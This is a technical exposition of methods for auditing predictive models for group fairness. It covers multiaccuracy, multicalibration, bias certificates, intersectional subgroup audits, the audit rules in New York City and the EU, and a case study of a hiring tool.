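Suppose that two equal-sized groups have average incomes of $40,000 and $60,000 and that the features fully reveal group membership. Then D is 0.2, R² is 1 and the added error is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. The correction that increases error least raises every prediction in the poorer group by $10,000 and lowers every prediction in the richer group by the same amount. If both groups started with an error of 0.02, both end at 0.03. Their errors were already equal, so by this section's criteria the correction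 makes both groups worse off with no benefit.

Squared error rises with the square of the amount removed, so closing half the gap adds only 0.0025. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations that compared whole distributions of predictions. Removing almost half the gap raised squared error by about a quarter as much as removing all of it.

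Hounzinhin and colleagues study tutoring software. Removing a real gap from the predictions makes the model overestimate, on average, the students who are behind, so a tutor that offers help when predicted success is low will offer them less. In a network that predicted whether a student would answer the next question correctly, removing the gap added 0.021 to the squared error on average. They argue that fairness should govern the decision about who gets help, and that the predictions should describe students as they are.

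### What current rules ask auditors to compute

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a bias audit of automated tools that screen job candidates or employees up for promotion. The audit must at least test for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each category's impact ratio by dividing the share of that category the tool selects by the highest share for any category. In the department's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.979.

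If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants. In a second example, 54.3 per cent of men and 44.7 per cent of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. The auditor repeats the calculation for combinations of sex, race and ethnicity to guard against fairness gerrymandering, where a model looks fair on each characteristic separately but not on combinations.

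None of these calculations uses an outcome y, such as how well a person later did the job. An employer could score candidates by lottery and expect ratios close to 1 in any large pool. A tool that ranked men accurately and women at random could also produce ratios close to 1. An auditor cannot detect a gap in errors from the required figures alone, but may calculate others. The rule requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, and one category in the department's example has a ratio of 0.33.

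The European Union's AI Act classifies systems for hiring and for judging creditworthiness as high-risk. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 10* (2026) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases, and must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. These provisions give legal support to the argument that developers should seek better data, but they do not specify a formula for bias or a largest permissible gap between groups.

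Technical standards are meant to give providers more concrete solutions, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists this delay among the reasons compliance has been harder than expected. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

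The same regulation makes group comparisons easier in one respect. An auditor cannot compare error rates by ethnicity or disability without knowing who belongs to each group, and European data protection law restricts the use of that information. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process it to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The regulation extends that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary.

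## The view that predictions should be unbiased within every group

The third view is that predictions for any group should on average be neither too high nor too low, because people act on the predicted number. A lender that uses the income model to set borrowing limits will lend too little to a group whose incomes the model underestimates. A welfare office that uses it to decide who needs help with rent will turn away people whose incomes the model overestimates. Squared error counts the two mistakes alike, so neither of the standards discussed so far shows whether a group's predictions tend to be too high or too low.

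An auditor who takes this view looks at the signed error, f(x) − y, which is positive for an overestimate and negative for an underestimate. Its average over a group is the model's bias on that group:

b = E[f(x) − y | g(x) = 1].

Suppose the model is $5,000 too low for every member of one group. For another group, it is $5,000 too low for half the members and $5,000 too high for the rest. The squared error is 0.0025 for both groups, but a lender using the model would shortchange the first group as a whole, while the errors in the second group offset each other.

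The best possible predictor f* has no bias on any group, because it gives the true average outcome for each combination of features. Unlike equal error rates, unbiasedness therefore never requires a developer to make good predictions worse. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with rain forecasts for ten winter days, made a year ahead. The forecast is 80 per cent every day in one city and 20 per cent every day in the other, and it then rains on eight days and two days respectively. Nobody could have made better forecasts, but some fairness criteria would count them as unequal treatment because the days that stayed dry had been given a much higher chance of rain in the first city. The paper makes the same point about Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general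 population. A company that lowered its risk estimates for Ashkenazi customers to equalise error rates would be misinforming them.

### Multiaccuracy

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, study the requirement that predictions be right on average within every group in a collection 𝒢. In the notation used here, a model is multiaccurate with tolerance α if

|E[g(x) · (f(x) − y)]| ≤ α for every group g in 𝒢.

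The product is zero for non-members, so the left-hand side equals the group weight times the size of the bias, w·|b|. With a tolerance of 0.001, the bias can be up to $5,000 for a group with a weight of 0.02, but only up to about $333 for a group with a weight of 0.30. Kim and colleagues state the definition for yes-or-no outcomes, but it works unchanged for incomes.

The collection may contain every group defined by a combination of four features, which is far too many to check by hand. Kim and colleagues instead train a second, simple model to predict the audited model's signed errors from people's features. If the second model can predict these errors for new people, the errors follow a pattern and the audited model fails the audit. Their algorithm then adjusts the predictions in the direction the second model indicates and repeats the audit until it finds no pattern larger than α.

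Researchers tested this method on a program that classified faces as male or female. The program misclassified 5.4 per cent of photographs overall, but 23.1 per cent of those of women and 20.4 per cent of those of Black women. The auditing model received neither race nor gender. After seven rounds of correction, the error rate fell to 11.3 per cent for women, 8.2 per cent for Black women and 4.1 per cent overall, but rose from 0.7 to 3.2 per cent for men. In a test on another set of photographs, the faces for which the auditing model predicted the largest errors were all women in the first round, and dark-skinned women in the second.

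### Multicalibration

A model is calibrated if the people who receive any given prediction have that average outcome:

E[y | f(x) = v] = v for every predicted value v.

A model's predictions can be unbiased for the whole population and still have opposite errors in two groups. Suppose a model predicts $40,000 for each of 500 nurses and 500 drivers, but the nurses actually average $45,000 and the drivers $35,000. The overall average is $40,000, as predicted, but the model underestimates the nurses by $5,000 on average and overestimates the drivers by the same amount.

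A multiaccuracy audit with nurses and drivers among its groups would catch this. But it would miss a model that predicts $30,000 for half the nurses, who earn $35,000 on average, and $50,000 for the other half, who earn $45,000 on average, because both the predictions and the incomes average $40,000 over all nurses. A lender that acted on these predictions would lend too little to the first half and too much to the second.

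Multicalibration rules out both failures. For numerical outcomes, it requires

E[y | f(x) = v, g(x) = 1] = v for every group g in 𝒢 and every predicted value v.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea for predicted probabilities, using the example of a mortgage lender. Members of some community are, on average, unlikely to repay. The lender's algorithm concentrates on applicants elsewhere, where the lender can make more money, and gives everyone in the community the same low probability of repaying. If that probability matches the community's true average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated within the community, but the lender still refuses the members who would have repaid.

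If some rule based on the recorded features picks out those members, an auditor can add them to 𝒢 as a group, and the single low number then violates multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore want 𝒢 to contain every large enough group that a computation of some fixed complexity can identify, not just a short list of protected groups. They don't include every possible set of people, because a set chosen after the outcomes are known may contain people who were just lucky. The recorded features also limit the protection. If the only recorded feature is community membership, no rule can separate the qualified applicants from the others.

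### How a bias becomes a certificate

An auditor who has measured a bias already has a better model to submit. Suppose f has a bias of b on a group. Let the alternative be f with b subtracted from every prediction for that group:

h(x) = f(x) − b.

For one member, the squared error of h is

(f(x) − b − y)² = (f(x) − y)² − 2b(f(x) − y) + b².

Now average over the group. The first term becomes L(f, g). The average of f(x) − y is b, so the middle term becomes −2b². Hence

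L(h, g) = L(f, g) − 2b² + b² = L(f, g) − b².

The improvement Δ is b², and the weighted improvement is w·b². Any group with nonzero bias therefore has a certificate of suboptimality, and at least b² of its error was avoidable.

For a group with a weight of 0.02 and a bias of 0.05, or $5,000, the improvement is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the weighted improvement is 0.02 × 0.0025 = 0.00005. Small biases count for very little because they are squared. Halving the bias to $2,500 would reduce the weighted improvement to a quarter of its size, 0.0000125.

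In practice the auditor subtracts an estimate a instead of the true bias b. The same algebra gives an improvement of b² − (a − b)². If the true bias is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.07, the improvement is 0.0021, so a rough estimate can still produce a valid certificate. If the estimate is more than twice the bias, or has the wrong sign, the shift makes the predictions worse.

The calculation also shows how much of a complaint bias can account for. In the running example, the best known alternative reduces the squared error on group B by 0.030. If the model's bias on group B were $5,000, a shift would reduce the error by 0.0025, a twelfth of that amount. Bias alone could explain the whole improvement only if it were about $17,300. The model can't be biased on group C, because a shift would then be a better alternative and group C has none, so its members have no complaint on this view either.

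### Comparing models on people with the same prediction

Shifting a group's predictions by a constant is the simplest repair. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) extends the link between bias and squared error to more complex repairs. It replaces the collection of groups with a class ℋ of models that can output any number. The class must be closed under rescaling and shifting, so that if it contains h, it also contains a·h + c for any constants a and c. Linear models and regression trees have this property.

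Consider only the people for whom the audited model predicts v. The model fails multicalibration on them if, for some h in ℋ,

E[h(x) · (y − v) | f(x) = v] = α, with α greater than zero.

If v is the right average for these people, this means that their outcomes tend to be higher where h is higher. They all received the same prediction, so the model has missed a pattern that h can see. The theorem states that ℋ then contains a model whose squared error on these people is lower than that of f by at least

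α² / E[h(x)² | f(x) = v].

In the proof, the better model is h′(x) = v + η·h(x), which adds a small multiple of h to the prediction v. For one person, this reduces the squared error by 2η·h(x)(y − v) − η²·h(x)². The average reduction is 2ηα − η²·E[h(x)²], which is largest when η = α / E[h(x)²], and substituting that value gives the bound.

The earlier formula is a special case. Let h be the rule for a group that makes up a share q of the people who receive the prediction v, and suppose the prediction is too low for the group by an amount b. Then α = q·b. Since h is either 0 or 1, the average of its square is q. The bound becomes q²b²/q = q·b², which is the weighted improvement computed over the people who receive the prediction v. If the prediction is too high for the group, using −h instead of h gives the same result.

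The converse needs f to be calibrated. If it is, and some h in ℋ has a squared error on these people that is lower by α, then f fails multicalibration on them by at least α/2. Because the people's average outcome is v, expanding the squares gives

improvement = 2·E[h(x)(y − v)] − E[(h(x) − v)²],

with both averages taken over people whose prediction is v. The last term subtracts something that cannot be negative, so E[h(x)(y − v)] must be at least half the improvement.

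If v is not calibrated, h might do better only because v is wrong for everybody. For example, if v predicts $10,000 for people who all earn nothing, an h that always predicts zero is better, but h(x)(y − v) is zero for each of them and so doesn't reveal v's error. Calibration is a small extra requirement, because ℋ contains the constant 1 and multicalibration with respect to ℋ therefore already includes it.

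Together, the two halves imply that a calibrated model is multicalibrated with respect to ℋ exactly when no model in ℋ has a lower squared error on any group of people who receive the same prediction. Every failure of multicalibration therefore yields a certificate, which consists of the group of people who receive the prediction v and the better model h′.

### An algorithm that repairs the failures

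Globus-Harris and colleagues turn the theorem into a training method, which needs only an ordinary program for fitting models from ℋ by least squares.

1. Round all the predictions to a grid, such as multiples of $500.
2. For each value on the grid, take the people who currently have that prediction and fit a model from ℋ to them.
3. Replace their predictions with those of the fitted model, and round again.
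4. Measure the overall squared error. If it has fallen by a set amount, go back to step 2 with the new predictions. If not, stop and keep the model from before the last round.

Suppose the model starts by predicting $40,000 for all nurses, and ℋ consists of small decision trees. A tree fitted to the nurses might separate new ones, who average $30,000, from experienced ones, who average $50,000. One round is not enough because the new nurses are then grouped with everyone else whose prediction is $30,000, and a tree fitted to this larger group may show a difference between them and, for example, part-time clerks.

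The method must stop because the squared error cannot fall below zero. Let α be the tolerance for multicalibration and B a limit on the squared values of the models in ℋ. The grid has steps of α/(2B), and the method continues only if the error falls by at least that amount in each round. With outcomes between 0 and 1, the error starts at 1 or less, so there can be at most 2B/α rounds. If α is 0.01 and B is 1, the grid steps are 0.005, or $500, and the limit is 200 rounds. A model with an initial squared error of 0.03 could improve by 0.005 at most six times.

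But a tolerance of 0.01 is far too loose to protect small groups. Globus-Harris and colleagues measure failure by squaring α at each predicted value and averaging the results. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the people and has a bias of $5,000 at every predicted value, its failure is (0.02 × 0.05)², or one millionth. Correcting the bias would lower the overall error by 0.00005, a hundredth of the reduction required for the method to run another round.

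Other researchers have noticed this weakness. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that a small group can show a small violation even when its calibration error is large, so it also reports the worst group's error after dividing by the group's size. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that existing methods use a list of groups fixed in advance and accept any group below the tolerance. It proposes checking every subgroup in the dataset against the observed outcomes and making no prediction where the check cannot be met.

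### Unbiased and still badly predicted

Before that algorithm runs, the model predicts $40,000 for every nurse. If half the nurses are new and half are experienced, their true average is $40,000, so the model is unbiased on nurses at the only value it predicts for them, and an audit of nurses as a group finds nothing wrong. But each prediction is $10,000 away from the best possible one, and 0.01 of the squared error is avoidable. An auditor who looks for better models would submit one that uses experience and immediately have a certificate.

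The bias auditor can reach the same result by adding new nurses to the list of groups. The bias is then plus $10,000 for new nurses and minus $10,000 for experienced ones, and two shifts remove the whole 0.01. How much the two kinds of audit differ therefore depends on how rich the collection of groups or the class ℋ is.

A large collection of groups is not necessarily a rich one. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that a model that predicts the population average for everyone is approximately multicalibrated even for a very large number of randomly chosen groups. A random group has nearly the same average income as the population, so the model has almost no bias on these groups and would pass the audit without using any features.

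They also show that ℋ must instead meet what they call the weak learning condition. On every set of people for whom the best possible predictor beats the best single number, some model in ℋ must also beat that number, even if only slightly. If the condition holds, every model that is exactly multicalibrated with respect to ℋ is the best possible predictor, and a bias audit can find everything that a search for certificates can. If it fails, some multicalibrated model has avoidable error that the audit will never detect.

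*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the confidence scores that accompany a language model's answers, gives an extreme case. Every answer gets a score of 0.8, and 80 per cent of the answers are right. The wrong ones all confuse minutes with hours. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but anyone who checked whether a question required converting units would know which answers were wrong. The average squared error is 0.16. Scores that took the question into account could avoid all of this error, but adjusting the existing scores without looking at the question cannot reduce it.

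Multicalibration can reduce overall accuracy when data are limited. In theory the loss is small. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any set of reference models, some multicalibrated predictor has a squared error within 6α of the best model's. In simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, May 2026), auditing more groups and finer ranges of predictions improved calibration but could slightly raise overall squared error, especially when it split the data into many small cells. Ye and Li recommend stopping the corrections early, at a point chosen by testing on held-out data.

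### What the auditor's tools can detect

Ye and Li also tested how the results depend on the information and the type of model an auditor uses. They generated artificial data with five continuous features and two yes-or-no features, labelled gender and ethnicity for illustration, which together define four groups. They audited a linear regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The forest was often more accurate overall, but it could have larger biases within groups. This can happen because a linear regression that has a group's indicator as an input must have an average error of zero on that group in its training data.

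The audits then corrected each model with one of three tools: constant shifts, linear models or decision trees.

| What the auditor could use | Reduction in group bias | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shifts, without separating the groups | Small | Small |
| Linear models or trees, with all features | Large | Large |
| Constant shifts within each of the four groups | Noticeable | Limited |
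| Any tool, without group information | Negligible | Limited |

As the formula predicts, adding a constant to every prediction in a group removes the bias b, but it reduces the squared error by only b² and leaves any pattern in the errors within the group. These shifts achieved little on a linear regression that already had the group features, because it had almost no group bias left to remove.

Ye and Li's auditor failed without group information, whereas Kim and colleagues reduced face-recognition errors for Black women without giving their auditor race or gender, probably because a photograph shows a good deal about both. Kim and colleagues say that their method works as long as the auditor's features are correlated with the missing categories. Ye and Li specify no such link between the group features and the other five, so their auditor had no way to infer membership. Withholding ethnicity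 from an auditor may therefore prevent the audit from working, unless other features reveal it. Ye and Li advise auditors to build known groups into the audit, and to use flexible tools such as trees when they do not know which groups matter.

Dey and colleagues ran controlled tests in which they knew the true errors. Each case had a true probability of 0.35 or 0.65 before any subgroup difference, and belonged to one of two equally common subgroups. In one set of tests, the scores were right on average at each level, but 0.10 too low for one subgroup and 0.10 too high for the other. In another set, the subgroups did not differ, but the scores were too extreme, at about 0.29 instead of 0.35 and 0.71 instead of 0.65. The table gives the share of 2,000 repetitions, each with 500 labelled cases, in which each audit reported an error.

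| Error in the scores | Audit by score only | Audit by subgroup only | Audit by score and subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Opposite errors in the two subgroups | 4.6% | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Scores too extreme | 67.7% | 5.4% | 55.8% |

The audits were set to raise a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time, so a figure near 5 per cent means that the audit detected nothing. The score-only audit is an ordinary calibration check, in which opposite subgroup errors cancel, as they did for the nurses and drivers. The subgroup audit misses the extreme scores because each subgroup has as many scores that are too low as too high. A shortage of data does not explain these failures, since the score-only audit still reported the subgroup errors only 5 per cent of the time with 2,000 cases.

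An audit that uses both features can detect both kinds of error, but it detected each kind less often than the narrower audit suited to that kind. When the subgroup errors were smaller, at 0.05, the combined audit detected them 13 per cent of the time with 100 cases, 44 per cent with 500 and 98 per cent with 2,000.

Dey and colleagues also tested an auditor like Kim and colleagues', which first learned to predict the errors from 500 additional labelled cases. It detected the subgroup errors 99.3 per cent of the time and the extreme scores 61.4 per cent of the time. It didn't need to be told which to look for, because its inputs included both the score level and the subgroup.

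## Which groups an audit should examine, and how they are found

An audit reveals problems only in the groups it examines, so examining more groups can reverse its result. The shortest lists of groups divide people by one protected attribute at a time, such as sex or race. Longer lists add combinations of attributes, or every group that some class of rules can describe. Auditors can also use an algorithm to form groups from the data.

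### Single attributes

Most statistical definitions of fairness in machine learning compare a few broad groups chosen in advance, such as racial groups. These groups are usually large enough for accurate estimates, and they match the categories in discrimination law. But auditing only these groups can miss unfair treatment of their combinations, a problem called fairness gerrymandering. Auditors in New York City look for it by combining sex, race and ethnicity. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a population that divides evenly by race and, independently, by sex. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman, and rejects everyone else. Its acceptance rate is 50% for each race and each sex, so an audit that checks race and sex separately finds no disparity.

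| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An audit by sex or by race alone can find an acceptance rate of 50 per cent in every group, even when the rates differ between combinations of sex and race. It can miss differences in error in the same way. If the mean squared error is 0.02 for Black men and white women and 0.08 for Black women and white men, and the four groups are the same size, the average is 0.05 for each sex and each race. Kearns and colleagues found similar disparities when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

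The problem has also come up in court. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) cites *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over a seniority system that disadvantaged Black women hired after 1970. The evidence showed no discrimination against women in general. The court refused to let the plaintiffs sue specifically as Black women, partly because the judge worried that protected classes would multiply.

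### Intersections

The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. For each yes-or-no attribute, a group's definition can require a yes, require a no or ignore the attribute, so d attributes give 3^d groups, including the whole population. The finest groups fix every attribute, and there are 2^d of them. The last column of the table shows the average size of these finest groups if the 485,906 people in the income data were divided among them.

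| Yes-or-no attributes | All intersections | Finest groups | People per finest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 121,477 |
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 15,185 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 475 |
| 18 | 387,420,489 | 262,144 | 2 |

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the point at which a group has so little data that the uncertainty about its disparity is larger than the disparity itself. It proposes counting only the part of each disparity that sampling variation cannot explain. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that data are also scarce when an auditor compares the best-served and worst-served of all subgroups. Auditors who favour intersectional groups therefore have to choose how finely to divide the population, and they usually leave out the smallest groups.

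An intersection can also combine a personal attribute with the circumstances in which a model is used. *CIFA* (2026), a method for auditing face analysis, checks demographic and contextual groups separately, then in combination. This distinguishes disparities that appear only in the combinations from those already visible in the separate checks. Groups below a minimum size are excluded when it reports the worst result.

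### A hiring tool that looked fair when results were pooled

In hiring, the job is the circumstance that matters. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. Models from a single vendor, pymetrics, then used the results to decide whether to recommend each applicant.

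Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at the vendor had earlier reported similar results.

Bommasani and colleagues then repeated the calculation for each position. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for testing many positions. By this standard, 10.6 per cent of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3 per cent on Asian applicants. These positions received 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7 per cent of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the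 most favoured group in each position, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told a trade journalist that a model might select too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, making the average look balanced (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). Sorting the positions into broad occupations still hid most of the problem. The combined ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.79 for Asian applicants and 0.65 for Black applicants.

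Both Dunham and the university's own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), say that 26 per cent of Black applicants applied to such positions. In the paper, 26 per cent is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7 per cent. Both accounts also say without qualification that the tool discriminated, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. Under US rules, a low ratio can prompt an investigation but does not settle it. The study also did not test whether the games predict success at work, so it gives no information about avoidable error.

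The study makes a strong case for auditing each position separately, which is also how US guidelines treat discrimination in hiring. Bommasani and colleagues note that this may conflict with New York City's guidance on its bias audit law, which gives an example of a vendor pooling data from several employers.

### Every group that a class of rules can describe

Nobody can list in advance every combination of attributes that might matter, so Kearns and colleagues specify a class of rules 𝒢 and audit every group that some rule in it describes. The class might contain all intersections, all small decision trees or all linear threshold rules. A linear threshold rule gives each attribute a number of points and selects people whose total exceeds a cutoff. The researchers who introduced multicalibration also favour this approach.

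Kearns and colleagues likewise leave out groups chosen with hindsight, such as exactly the people a classifier got wrong. Limiting the complexity of the rules that define groups excludes most such groups, because a simple rule can rarely pick out everyone the model got wrong and nobody else.

The chosen class still leaves out some groups. A linear threshold rule can pick out Black women, but it cannot pick out Black men and white women together without including someone else. A broad class also contains groups that are hard to discuss. In one experiment, Kearns and colleagues audited all the linear threshold groups that eighteen protected attributes could define, and a member of such a group might have to add up eighteen numbers to learn that she belonged to it.

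An auditor must also be able to identify the group from recorded features. The income data records who has difficulty hearing because the survey included a question about it. Without that question, an auditor could find these people only through other features correlated with poor hearing.

An auditor may be unable to prove part of the error if an attribute is not recorded. Suppose a model's predictions are $10,000 too low for half of a group and right on average for the other half, and only an unrecorded attribute separates the halves. An auditor who had that attribute could reduce the group's squared error by 0.005. Without it, the best repair is to raise the prediction for everyone in the group by $5,000, which reduces the error by 0.0025.

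About 60 per cent of applicants in the hiring data had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing entries and left out positions where too few applicants had reported their race. Their results for Black applicants therefore cover only 772 of the 1,746 positions, and they expect the true amount of adverse impact to be higher.

An outside auditor may have less information than the developer. Kearns and colleagues allow for an auditor who sees protected attributes but does not know that other inputs exist, such as a credit-scoring company's data on what people buy. This auditor can compare racial groups but cannot define groups by what people buy.

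### Searching for the best certificate

When a class contains millions of groups, an auditor needs a method that finds the badly served ones without checking each in turn. In the bias bounty paper, Globus-Harris and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. Given a class of groups 𝒢 and a class of alternative models ℋ, the task is to find the pair (g, h) with the largest weighted improvement:

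maximise w · (L(f, g) − L(h, g)) over all g in 𝒢 and h in ℋ.

In a sample of n people, w is the number of members divided by n, and each error is an average over the same members. The number of members cancels, leaving

(1/n) · Σ g(xᵢ) · [(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²].

A group's weighted improvement is the fraction of people who belong to it multiplied by the average amount by which h is more accurate than f for its members. In the running example, this is 0.30 × 0.003 = 0.0009 for group A and 0.02 × 0.030 = 0.0006 for group B, so a search would return A first.

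#### A model that may defer

One of the two methods in the bias bounty paper searches for groups with a model that can answer yes, answer no or defer to the audited model. Each answer gets a penalty of −1 if it corrects one of the audited model's mistakes, 1 if it is wrong where the audited model was right, and 0 if it agrees or defers.

1. Fit one regression tree that predicts the cost of a yes from a person's features, and another that predicts the cost of a no.
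2. For each person, choose whichever of the three options has the lowest predicted cost. The people on whom the new model does not defer, and its answers for them, give g and h.
3. If the weighted improvement is large enough, use h for the members of g, and start again with the combined model as the one under audit.

Minimizing the average cost maximizes the weighted improvement w·Δ, because the average cost equals −w·Δ. The same is true for a numerical prediction v if its cost is (v − y)² − (f(x) − y)² and the cost of deferring is still 0.

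In practice, the trees find only an approximate answer. Globus-Harris and colleagues compared this search with a simpler procedure that took eleven demographic groups in order and trained a model for each. Across those groups in thirteen states, the simpler procedure's error rate was lower by an average of 1.8 percentage points, although the search had the lower average error rate for five of the groups. That is a fairly good result for a search that had not been given those groups. The groups it found were hard to interpret, because each depended on comparing two trees up to seven levels deep.

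#### Alternating between the group and the model

The other method suits an auditor who has already chosen 𝒢 and ℋ. It improves one half of the pair at a time.

1. Start with any group g.
2. Keep g fixed and train h on its members alone. This gives the best h for that group, because w and L(f, g) do not depend on h.
3. Keep h fixed and take the people for whom f and h give different answers. Label each person 1 if h is right and 0 if f is right, and train a rule from 𝒢 to predict these labels from the features. This rule is the new g.
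4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weighted improvement rises by less than a set amount ε.

Both training steps are ordinary classification problems, so an auditor can use standard software. The weighted improvement lies between −1 and 1, and each round raises it by at least ε, so there are at most 2/ε rounds.

But the method can stop at a local optimum, a pair where changing only g or only h brings no improvement. Suppose a model predicts $40,000 for everyone, while nurses average $46,000 and an equally large group of drivers averages $30,000. The auditor has two alternative models, one that always predicts $50,000 and one that always predicts $30,000.

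| Improvement Δ | Predict $50,000 | Predict $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.002 | −0.022 |
| Drivers | −0.030 | 0.010 |

A search that starts with nurses selects the model that predicts $50,000. That model gives a larger improvement for nurses than for drivers, so the search stops there, with an improvement of 0.002. It never tries the other model on drivers, where the improvement would be five times as large. The auditor could avoid this by starting a search from every group, but only if they could list them all.

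### Why no search is always fast

Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a class of groups is as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, some rule in a class predicts yes-or-no labels noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find a rule that does at least slightly better than a coin toss.

The connection comes from treating the classifier's decisions as the labels. Suppose a classifier accepts half the population, and a group with weight w has an acceptance rate that differs from one half by β. Someone who knows only whether a person belongs to the group can then guess the decisions with accuracy

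1/2 + 2wβ.

In the gerrymandering example, Black women have a weight of 1/4 and an acceptance rate of zero, so β is 1/2 and the accuracy is 3/4. The guess "reject Black women, accept everyone else" has this accuracy because it is wrong only about white men. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies a group with an unusual acceptance rate. A fast method for either problem would therefore give a fast method for the other.

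Computer scientists believe that no method for weak agnostic learning is fast on all data, even for intersections of yes-or-no attributes or linear threshold rules. If so, the same is true of audits of acceptance rates or false positive rates. But Kearns and colleagues stress that an ordinary learning method that solves the prediction problem on a particular dataset also solves the audit there. They used simple regression methods in their own experiments.

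Without a guarantee, though, an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a model is fair. Hsu and colleagues looked for guarantees under the assumption that people's features follow a normal distribution. They found an efficient method for auditing linear threshold groups whose boundary passes through the centre of the distribution. Every such group contains half the population, so the method is little help with small groups. For linear threshold groups in general, they proved that even deciding whether a mistreated group exists is intractable, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

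Certificates add another difficulty because the auditor must find the best model as well as the best group. Okoroafor showed in October 2026 that finding the best pair can be intractable even when finding either one alone is easy. The pair's value depends on the product of g(x) and h(x), so the problem is simple when one is fixed but not when both can vary. The result does not rule out training a model that serves every group well without this search, but it is still unknown whether that can be done with as little data.

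Some classes of groups are much easier to search. Five attributes with ten categories each define 161,051 intersections, including those that leave some attributes unspecified, but each person belongs to only 2⁵ = 32 of them. The groups' shares of the population therefore add up to at most 32, so at most 3,200 groups can each contain 1 per cent or more of the population. Okoroafor uses this fact to find the large groups in a sample and train one model for each, with no joint search.

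### Groups learned from data

Auditors can avoid specifying rules by letting an algorithm propose groups. Many such programs look for groups on which one model makes unusual errors. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a technique from psychological testing that checks whether a test works the same way for different people. It uses numerical features such as age directly, whereas earlier tools such as SliceFinder and SliceLine need them divided into bands. It also separates a disparity into systematic bias and variance.

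Groups formed from one model's errors may be of little use for auditing another. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (November 2026), Modenesi, Chen and colleagues instead form "pockets" of people whose features predict the outcome in similar ways. They don't use the model's errors, race or sex to form the pockets, so the same pockets can be used for several models and several demographic comparisons.

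1. Divide the data at random, with 30 per cent for forming pockets, 30 per cent for the audit and the rest for training models where necessary. Keep all the records from one hospital or other unit together.
2. Train a random forest to predict the outcome. Each of its trees sorts people into final categories, or leaves, and two people are similar if they share a leaf in many trees.
3. Link each person to about thirty of the most similar people, keeping only links that run both ways, and divide the resulting network into closely connected pockets.
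4. Fix the pockets, and assign each person in the audit data to the one whose members they most resemble. Leave out people with no clear match.
5. Within each pocket, calculate the average of f(x) − y, and compare this average between demographic groups.

Trees mostly split on features that help to predict the outcome, so people who differ only in irrelevant ways still tend to share leaves. However, the forest can blur an error that follows a single strong predictor. The combined audit therefore adds a second set of pockets, built by weighting each feature by its coefficient in a linear model of the outcome.

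The audit flags a group only if a confidence interval for its average error excludes zero. The intervals are wide enough to account for testing many groups at once. The report lists groups with too few people as untested, so that readers don't mistake a lack of data for a passing result.

#### Where the pockets won and lost

Modenesi and colleagues tested the method by planting errors in otherwise perfect predictions. They scored each audit from 0 to 1, with high scores for flagging most of the affected people and few others. In 17 scenarios, the error affected one demographic group within some range of features. The combined audit beat the strongest alternative way of forming groups in 15 of them, by 0.17 to 0.35, and one comparison was inconclusive.

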